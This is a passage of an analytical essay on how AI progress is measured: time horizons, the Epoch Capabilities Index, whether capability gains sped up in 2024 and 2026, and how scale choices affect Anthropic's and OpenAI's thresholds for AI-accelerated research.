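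That is a good reason to use the logarithm for the next few months, but a weaker one for the next few years. Nguyen and Fithian see no guarantee that difficulty will keep rising steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond the tasks in the data, which took up to about 30 hours. If two-month tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-week tasks, horizons could jump from two weeks to two months. They could also stall if a month-long project requires some ability that shorter tasks never test, such as noticing after three weeks that the original plan was wrong.

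Kwa and colleagues' best-known forecast, made in 2025, covers some of this range. They extended a straight line on a logarithmic axis and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. If the horizon instead rose linearly in hours from now on, as in the first row of the table, AI would reach a one-month horizon a few months after those five years ended.

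### Rankings, crossing dates and "twice as capable"

Models keep the same ranking by time horizon when minutes are replaced with their logarithm, but the ranking can change with the success rate used to define the horizon. Suppose model A completes half of all 8-hour tasks and 80% of 1-hour tasks, while model B completes half of all 6-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. Model A has the longer horizon at 50% success, but model B has the longer one at 80%. This can happen under METR's original method because it estimates a separate slope for each model. A company that wants to leave an AI system unsupervised may care more about the 80% ranking.

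The dates at which horizons pass a working day or a working week also survive a change of capability scale. By METR's figures, Opus 4.5's horizon was below an 8-hour day and Opus 4.6's was above it. These dates are still uncertain. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it tests some models late and skips others, so an untested model may have crossed first. Errors in the human completion times matter more. If the true horizons are all METR's figures multiplied or divided by 2.3, then at the current pace of growth each crossing happened about four months earlier or later, respectively, than METR's graph shows.

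The claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another does not survive a change of scale, even if its time horizon is exactly twice as long. Vaintrob suggests showing how much better models have become by putting sample outputs side by side. Another way, which gives a number, is to measure how much time a better model saves. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This ratio doesn't depend on how one scores the programs, because it compares the times at which the two groups reached equal results. It applies only to that task, and the newer model might save more time on another,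 or none.

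## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the 2024 speed-up

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. To cover a wider range of tasks, Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tracks its own models with an internal version. On Epoch's index, the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If speed really changed that suddenly, every smooth rescaling would show the same change, so this claim is stronger than most about acceleration.

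### From benchmark scores to one number

Raw benchmark scores are hard to combine because benchmarks differ in difficulty and no model has taken all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. A model therefore scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The formula has the same form as those for Elo ratings and METR's time horizons.

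The slope α, which psychologists call *discrimination*, measures how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. The same improvement on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, takes about 35 points.

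A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but there is enough overlap to compare models that share no benchmark.

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, and the newest model scores 50% on the hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 4 units apart. The newest model is therefore 4 units more capable than the old one.

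The predicted scores depend only on α(C − D), so adding 10 to every capability C and difficulty D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope α. The fit therefore determines C only up to a shift and a stretch, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on Epoch's current scale.

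If the equation is correct, the index is an interval scale, so we can say that one improvement was twice as large as another, but not that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What the S-shaped curve contributes

Even these intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Suppose we replace every capability C with g(C), where g is any order-preserving rescaling. We can then redraw each benchmark's curve so that a model at g(C) gets the score it used to get at C. The redrawn curves still rise with capability and predict the same scores, so benchmark results can't give us a reason to prefer the old scale to the new one.

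The only objection to the new scale is that its curves no longer share the same S shape. If we drop the requirement that they do, the scores give only a ranking. Psychologists call this weaker approach Mokken scaling, and Lewis points out that it allows any order-preserving rescaling of the measured ability.

The S-curve isn't the only curve that fits the data, either. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. But the two curves space models differently. If three models score 50%, 73% and 96% on the same benchmark, the capability gaps between them are equal on the straight line, while on the S-curve the second gap is 2.2 times the first.

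Lewis thinks the choice between these two curves matters little for the broad picture, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. The assumption that very different benchmarks all share one curve is more doubtful.

Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so a different mix of benchmarks could change their rank.

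### Was GPT-5 a bigger step than GPT-4?

Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, and concluded that the second step was possibly twice as large as the first. The exact ratio is 1.6. The comparison depends heavily on the scale, as we can see by converting the three values with the paper's own formulas:

| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second step divided by first |
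|---|---|---|---|
| Index, in the paper's units | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Predicted score on WinoGrande | 10.2 percentage points | 9.7 percentage points | 0.95 |
| Predicted time horizon | 3.6 minutes | 152 minutes | 42 |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, and each has an intelligible unit.

The result surprised Ho and colleagues, because many people had been less impressed by GPT-5 than by GPT-4. They suggest that the many good models released between the two made GPT-5 seem less remarkable, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because few benchmarks cover it. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the modelling assumptions determine the sizes of the steps, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

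Epoch AI is more confident. In its *FAQ*, it describes the scale as "linear" and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about need not be linear in the index. The claim about impressiveness could at least be tested by asking experienced users which of two upgrades impressed them more. The reaction to GPT-5 is anecdotal evidence against it.

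### The evidence for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted a single straight line to them, then two lines joined at a break, and tried 5,000 dates for the break. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

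Epoch then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data. The two joined lines beat the single line in 80 to 90% of the resamples, depending on the penalty for the extra parameters. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so 8 April is only a rough estimate.

Ho and colleagues had also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the doubling they required to call it an acceleration. When they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average, so a break in one series is weak evidence by itself.

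Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, on four measures of capability. It fits each curve to the early data, checks the curve's predictions for the next six months, then adds another data point and repeats the process.

Two separate lines, one for *reasoning models* and one for all others, gave the best predictions on three of the measures: the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

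The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Epoch cautions that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

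In an update based on September 2026 data, Epoch AI estimated the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

### Why the break seems to come too early

The break came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and even the 90% interval for its date ends in August. That timing is odd if reasoning models caused the speed-up. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes the same puzzle for time horizons, where the faster trend starts in February or March 2024 and includes several models that don't reason step by step.

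This may be partly because two joined lines can't represent a jump. In Epoch's update, the trend for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024, when the trend for other models was at 132.6. If we extend the reasoning trend backwards, it meets the other one in about February 2024. A method that allows only joined lines will tend to put the bend months too early, even if nothing changed then.

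But progress among models without step-by-step reasoning also looks uneven. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, no model scored higher on the index for almost a year. Models of this kind then set nine new records among themselves between February 2024 and February 2025. The timing of both the gap and the records depends only on how the index ranks the models.

However, the number of records is a poor measure of speed because it depends on how often companies release models. Lewis imagines a company with a far better model in reserve, which it could release all at once or in a hundred small upgrades. Both plans would end with the same model on the same date, but counting records would make the second look like an unprecedented burst of progress.

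A more useful measure is how long non-reasoning models took to outscore o1-mini. The first to do so was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. By that comparison, reasoning put o1-mini about five and a half months ahead, and that lead would be the same if the index spaced its scores differently.

### Sharp and gradual acceleration

If the index's growth suddenly rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, growth at that moment would become 1.85 times as fast on every smooth rescaling, but the ratio is harder to measure on other scales. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If we use that rule to convert the index to minutes, the horizon gains 11 times as much in the year after the break as in the year before. Comparing one month on either side lowers the ratio to 2.1, but new records came only about every three months, which is too infrequent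 to measure speed over a single month.

The evidence doesn't show that the break was sharp. Epoch's first analysis didn't compare the two joined lines with smooth exponential growth. The later analysis included several smooth accelerating curves, and on each of the three measures that sped up, some of these curves predicted almost as well as the best fit.

A smooth rescaling can completely remove a gradual acceleration. For example, if the index follows a + b·e^(ct), with positive b and c, then the logarithm of (index − a) rises in a straight line over time.

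According to Epoch's FAQ, changes in the index's slope "indicate faster or slower progress". This is true of a sharp break on any smooth rescaling of the index, but to say the same of a gradual change, we must also assume that the index is linear in capability.

The comparison between 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for ordinary ones has a similar weakness. The record-setting reasoning models score from 137 to 162 and the ordinary ones from 126 to 138, so the two groups hardly overlap. A smooth rescaling that stretched the lower levels and compressed the higher ones could make both groups improve at the same rate.

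Education researchers have dealt with the same problem for longer. American surveys show a gap in reading scores between Black and white pupils that grows in the first years of school. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang asked whether the gap would still grow on other scales that rank the pupils in the same order. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in another.

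For example, suppose one pupil's score rises from 20 to 60 and another's rises from 25 to 72. The gap grows from 5 points to 12, but the second pupil's lead shrinks from 25% to 20%, so the gap narrows on a logarithmic scale. The effect of the scale doesn't cancel out here because the comparison is between pupils at different levels and different ages.

The index has even more in common with *vertical scaling*, in which researchers link tests for different ages to follow children's progress through school. Lewis reports that this progress seems to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method used, and that little evidence shows which method is right. Epoch links easy benchmarks to hard ones in much the same way, but with far less data.

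### Whether the index has a kink

Even a perfectly sharp break could come from the index if its scale has a kink at the level the best models reached in 2024. Lewis argues that it may have one. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are good at these tasks, so the index may have begun to measure a somewhat different ability just as models that excelled at it arrived.

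Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without regularisation, a step in the fitting that pulls all the slopes towards zero.

Tasks with many steps could explain the sharper discrimination, because a small improvement in the underlying skill produces a large improvement in the score. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%.

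The equation includes each benchmark's slope, so sharper benchmarks needn't distort the index. But the fit estimates the slopes of new benchmarks from models that also took older ones, and strong models score near the top of the older ones, where the exact shape of the curve matters most. Suppose two models score 95% and 97.5% on an old benchmark with a slope of 1. By the standard curve, they are 0.7 units apart. If flawed questions make 98% the highest possible score, they are 1.8 units apart. Epoch adjusts for such limits, according to Lewis, but the example shows how much the estimated gap can depend on the curve's shape near the top.

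Lewis sees signs of the same distortion in Epoch's other measures. METR's task suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and models' scores start to climb faster at about the point where they finish the short ones. In Epoch's mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 is 30 to 40% less discriminating than the rest. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope, has no join between old and new tests and shows no acceleration. If Lewis is right, the three measures that show acceleration share a flaw, so they don't confirm each other.

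But Epoch's explanation also fits WeirdML, so that case doesn't favour either side. Lewis calls the whole argument far from conclusive and lists several weaknesses. The division at 2024 is arbitrary, and Lewis had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates. Newer benchmarks may really be more discriminating, and the index may be correctly allowing for that. Older benchmarks may look less discriminating only because most of the tested models are recent and score near the top on them. This could explain the 1.5 figure without any kink in the index.

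The speed-up could also reflect companies training their models for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Models did only 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference could be due to chance. This makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a kink, because the newer benchmarks in both groups may favour reasoning.

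One commenter on Lewis's post said that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. But Epoch still uses the index as a linear scale. Its September update, which uses data from after the post, describes progress since the first reasoning models as linear, at 14 points a year.

Refitting the index without the newer benchmarks would show whether the break disappears. Lewis did not try this, because removing data would probably hide even a real break.

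Another test would check whether models speed up at a particular score, as a kink in the index would imply, or on a particular date, as a change in the pace of research would. If the index has a kink at about 127, the best models' score in April 2024, other groups of models should appear to speed up when they reach 127, even if they reach it much later. Open-weight models reached 127 too soon after the best models to be useful here, since Llama 3.1-405B passed it in July 2024. Smaller models took longer. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma models went from 122 in June 2024 to 131 in March 2025, but two data points can't show whether they sped up in between.

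## Two years of progress in one: Anthropic's threshold and METR's 2026 assessment

Anthropic uses its version of Epoch's index to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. One of the safety thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, depends on this judgment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The policy calls this "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By early November 2026, Anthropic had told investors that it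 "may imminently meet" the threshold.

OpenAI set a comparable threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, one sign that AI can fully automate research is that it produces a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks). The pace has to last for several months.

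Both thresholds compare today's progress with past progress. Today's models start from a higher level, so a change of scale can change the result. This is true of OpenAI's threshold even though it divides one length of time by another. One is the time taken for the step from o1 to o3, and the other is the time taken for a step between two much better models. Someone must first decide that the two steps are equally large, which is a claim about intervals.

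### Mythos Preview's five months

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first big departure from the company's trend. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

Like any count of months or years ahead of a trend, this figure depends on the scale, but the ranking of the models depends on it less. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored lower and was only 1.0 point above the line. We could measure how long the Opus models took to catch up, which would give the lead in months on any scale.

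Anthropic also estimated how much faster its models were improving. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the company fits two joined lines to their scores. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't recompute it.

If the lines join at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If they join at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The threshold of 2 lies between these results, so whether progress had doubled depended on which model marked the start of the new period. The higher estimate is based on only two months of progress.

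Anthropic was more confident about the cause. It attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers working without significant help from AI, though it kept the details secret. By that account, Mythos Preview didn't meet the threshold, no matter how early it arrived.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on much more internal evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed employees in about fifteen sessions and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.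 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement behind the estimate is Anthropic's index, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year produces about as much progress as two years did before.

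The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis. Including models from all developers brought it down to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone would fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

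METR guesses AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even people who saw the redacted material could interpret much of it in several ways. METR quotes one Anthropic researcher who favours a non-AI explanation for the speed-up, but that explanation is redacted.

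The index is therefore the main part of the case that outsiders can examine, and the part that depends most on the choice of scale. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary leaves out the index and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

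In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in all these estimates, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

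### The same year on three scales

Suppose an index rises by 13.6 points a year for 19 months, the length of METR's baseline period, and then by 25.8 points a year, 1.9 times as fast, for 12 months. Let x be the number of points gained since the start, and replace x with 1 − e^(−0.027x). This rescaling is smooth and has a clear meaning. If each extra point on the index lets models do about 2.7% of the remaining tasks on some list, the new value is the share of the list that they can do.

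After 19 months, x is 21.5 and the share is 0.441. After another 12 months, x is 47.3 and the share is 0.721. The share rose by 0.278 a year in the first period and 0.281 a year in the second, so its average speed barely changed.

We can construct a third scale by using the rule that 5 points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon and starting from a horizon of 10 minutes.

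| Speed per year | Index points | Share of tasks | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the first 19 months | 13.6 | 0.28 | 119 |
| Average over the next 12 months | 25.8 | 0.28 | 6,877 |
| Second average divided by first | 1.9 | 1.0 | 58 |
| Just before the break | 13.6 | 0.21 | 373 |
| Just after the break | 25.8 | 0.39 | 708 |
| Speed after divided by speed before | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

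Depending on the scale, comparing the two averages shows that progress sped up 1.9-fold, 58-fold or not at all. In minutes, the ratio of the averages would be 9 even if the index had kept rising at 13.6 points a year. But at the break, the speed of progress rises 1.9-fold on all three scales, because the models are at the same level just before and just after it.

METR's estimate would also survive a smooth rescaling if Anthropic's pace had changed suddenly, but the published graph is consistent with other shapes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pair of posts on LessWrong, fitted different lines to it. One version has a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay favors the explanation that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. If the speed-up was that gradual, a smooth rescaling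 could remove it.

A jump also weakens the comparison of slopes, because the models just after it are at a higher level than those just before. If the jump was 5.8 points, the new slope on the share-of-tasks scale would be 1.39 times the old one, instead of 1.63. A scale that flattened more sharply over those 5.8 points could make the two slopes equal, but the jump would remain.

dprkay also suspects that the index may tend to produce straight lines. People design new benchmarks in response to better models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks, so this bend, like the one in 2024, could partly come from the tests.

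The choice of baseline also matters. On Epoch's index, progress had already become 1.85 times as fast in 2024. Multiplying that by METR's 1.9 puts today's pace at about 3.5 times the pace before 2024, although the two figures come from different indices. Anthropic's policy limits the choice of baseline by requiring a comparison with the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic still has to decide when AI began to contribute much to research, because the baseline ends there.

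### Progress with AI and without it

We can avoid comparing different years by comparing how fast a company improves its models with AI help to how fast it would improve them without that help, starting from the same models. The ratio of these speeds is the *uplift* from AI. Both speeds are at the same capability level, so their ratio does not change under any smooth rescaling. However, we can observe only the speed with AI, because nobody can rerun 2026 at Anthropic without it.

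Anthropic has used this comparison too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The policy's first condition is a different test, which compares progress with past progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* precisely defines uplift in researchers' own work. An uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. This definition equates two ways of working, so nobody has to put a number on the value of the research.

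Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 time-horizon paper, estimated this uplift in July 2026. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest version of his model,

research output = √(code × other work).

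With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83.

This claim doesn't depend on how we measure amounts of research. A researcher without AI who did everything 2.83 times as fast would produce 2.83 times as much code and 2.83 times as much other work. By the formula, that researcher's output would equal that of the researcher with AI. Squaring all the output figures would leave the two researchers equal, so the uplift would still be 2.83.

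The formula assumes that extra code can, to a particular degree, make up for a lack of other work. Kwa varied that degree by changing the *elasticity of substitution*, which is low if the two kinds of work are useful only together and high if one can easily replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
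| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because all three rows must match the same eightfold rise in code. If code is of little use without other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must make each remaining hour of coding 23 times as productive. If code can replace other work, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same rise.

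The number of lines is a weaker basis. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task, by a rough central estimate. Correcting for this, and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for a minor check, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. But the model excludes any help AI gives with work other than code. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

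Surveys are an alternative to counting lines, but people are poor judges of their own uplift. In the same experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI partly explains their error, and Anthropic's staff are more experienced. But METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

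### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers 2.5 times as productive doesn't make models improve 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

With unchanged compute, an uplift of 2.5 makes progress 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of 3.5.

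Anthropic's calculation implies a much smaller effect. In April, its staff reported an average uplift of about 4 from Mythos Preview, and the company said that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times as large. An uplift of 40 doubles the pace of progress if the exponent is 0.19 rather than 0.55. This is a large disagreement about how much computing power limits research, but it doesn't depend on the capability scale, because both exponents describe how speed at a given level depends on researchers' productivity.

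Kwa also shows that the two ways of measuring a speed-up can give very different results. Suppose compute grows eightfold over the next two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. By Greenblatt's rule, the growth in compute makes progress about 2.5 times as fast and AI help doubles it again, so research advances 5.1 times as fast. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution, Anthropic would only just have reached it. Someone worried about how little time society has to react would probably care more about the total speed-up.

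METR's figures imply a similar gap. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without that contribution would be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of 1.6. This is close to Kwa's estimate of 1.66 but less robust, because it relies on a before-and-after ratio on Anthropic's index. It also omits any help that AI was already giving during the baseline period. Still, the calculation shows how a company could report both that its progress had roughly doubled and that AI had not yet doubled it.

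### Wording a threshold that survives

As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities progress without a specified scale. One remedy would be to specify an index, its benchmarks, the baseline dates and the method for fitting the lines. Whether the slope of that index had doubled would then not depend on anyone's view of capability. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the definition would have to settle in advance. The result would still describe only one index, and an index dominated by well-specified tasks could miss a slowdown in other work.

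A threshold could avoid capability scales altogether by comparing the time needed to reach the same result. For example:

> Starting from our current best model and with the same computing power, our researchers reach a specified result with AI in at most half the time they would need without it.

The result could be a new model that beats the current one on an agreed set of tasks. Both durations then have the same start and end, so their ratio stays the same under any order-preserving rescaling, even one with kinks. The wording also excludes growth in compute, which Anthropic's policy excludes with a separate condition.

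Anthropic could estimate the ratio by randomly assigning research teams to work with or without AI, much as METR assigned people to Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 in its pilot study. Getting researchers to work without AI may be the hardest part. Kwa reports that METR had already been unable to run one randomised trial because developers preferred to use AI. The threshold could instead compare against an older AI system, so that nobody has to work without AI. Experiments lasting a few days would still provide little evidence about training runs that last months, where computing power may matter more than researchers' speed.

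OpenAI could fix its threshold by using the step from o1 to o3 as the test instead of an example. A team with today's AI would start with o1 and the computing power of 2024, and would have to match o3 in a fifth of the original time. Both durations would then cover the same gain in capability. However, today's researchers and AI systems would have much more information about how to build reasoning models than the original team had, so some of the time saved would come from hindsight.

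Both companies could also choose levels and dates beforehand. A company might promise to act if any of its models reaches a stated score on a fixed set of benchmarks before July 2027. Changing the capability scale wouldn't change whether or when a model reached that level. To choose the date, the company would have to forecast normal progress, which requires an assumption about how to extend the trend, but it would make that assumption before it knew the result. Reaching the level early wouldn't show that AI was responsible, so the company would still need the experiments to measure AI's contribution.

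## Loss curves and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Many forecasts of AI progress start from *loss*, the measure of error that developers train a language model to reduce. Developers can predict a large model's loss quite well from the losses of small ones, but they have been much less successful at predicting which tasks the large model will be able to do. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew.

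Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If the token that comes next had probability q, the loss on that token is −ln(q), measured in nats. This is 0 if q was 1, 0.69 if q was one half, and 2.3 if q was one tenth. The model's overall loss is the average loss per token over a large amount of text. A model that always split its probability equally among nine tokens, including the correct one, would have a loss of 2.2 nats.

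As training compute C grows, loss falls along a power law,

L = E + A · C^(−α),

where researchers estimate the constants E, A and α from small models. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, derive the law from a more detailed one, in which the loss above E is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the model gets larger and the other as it trains on more data. Compute is proportional to model size times data, and the best division between the two leaves a single power of compute. If both terms have an exponent of 0.3, for example, α is 0.15.

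The law describes well-tuned models. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 training configurations for each small model size, they saw no law, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

### Three readings of one loss curve

Suppose E is 1.7 nats, α is 0.15, and a model trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations has a loss of 2.7 nats. Using a hundred times as much compute then halves the gap between the loss and E, from 1 nat to 0.5.

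| Training compute (operations) | Loss L | Halvings of (L − E) | 1/(L − E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 0 | 1 |
| 10²² | 2.20 | 1 | 2 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.95 | 2 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.825 | 3 | 8 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by half as much as the one before, so returns seem to diminish. The returns are constant if we count how many times the loss halves, and they grow if we measure the reciprocal of the loss. The four models rank in the same order on all three scales.

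The claim that returns are diminishing is therefore true of loss in nats. But as with minutes of time horizon, the unit gives us no reason to assume that equal changes in loss are equal changes in capability.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that small gains in accuracy on each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, the longest task it completes half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% lengthens that task from 69 steps to 138. Raising p again to 99.75% is half as large a gain in accuracy but adds about twice as many steps, bringing the total to 277.

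The paper tested models on a task with very easy steps, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more steps. The formula is only a rough guide, because models that answered without step-by-step reasoning made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes.

### Wei and colleagues' emergent abilities

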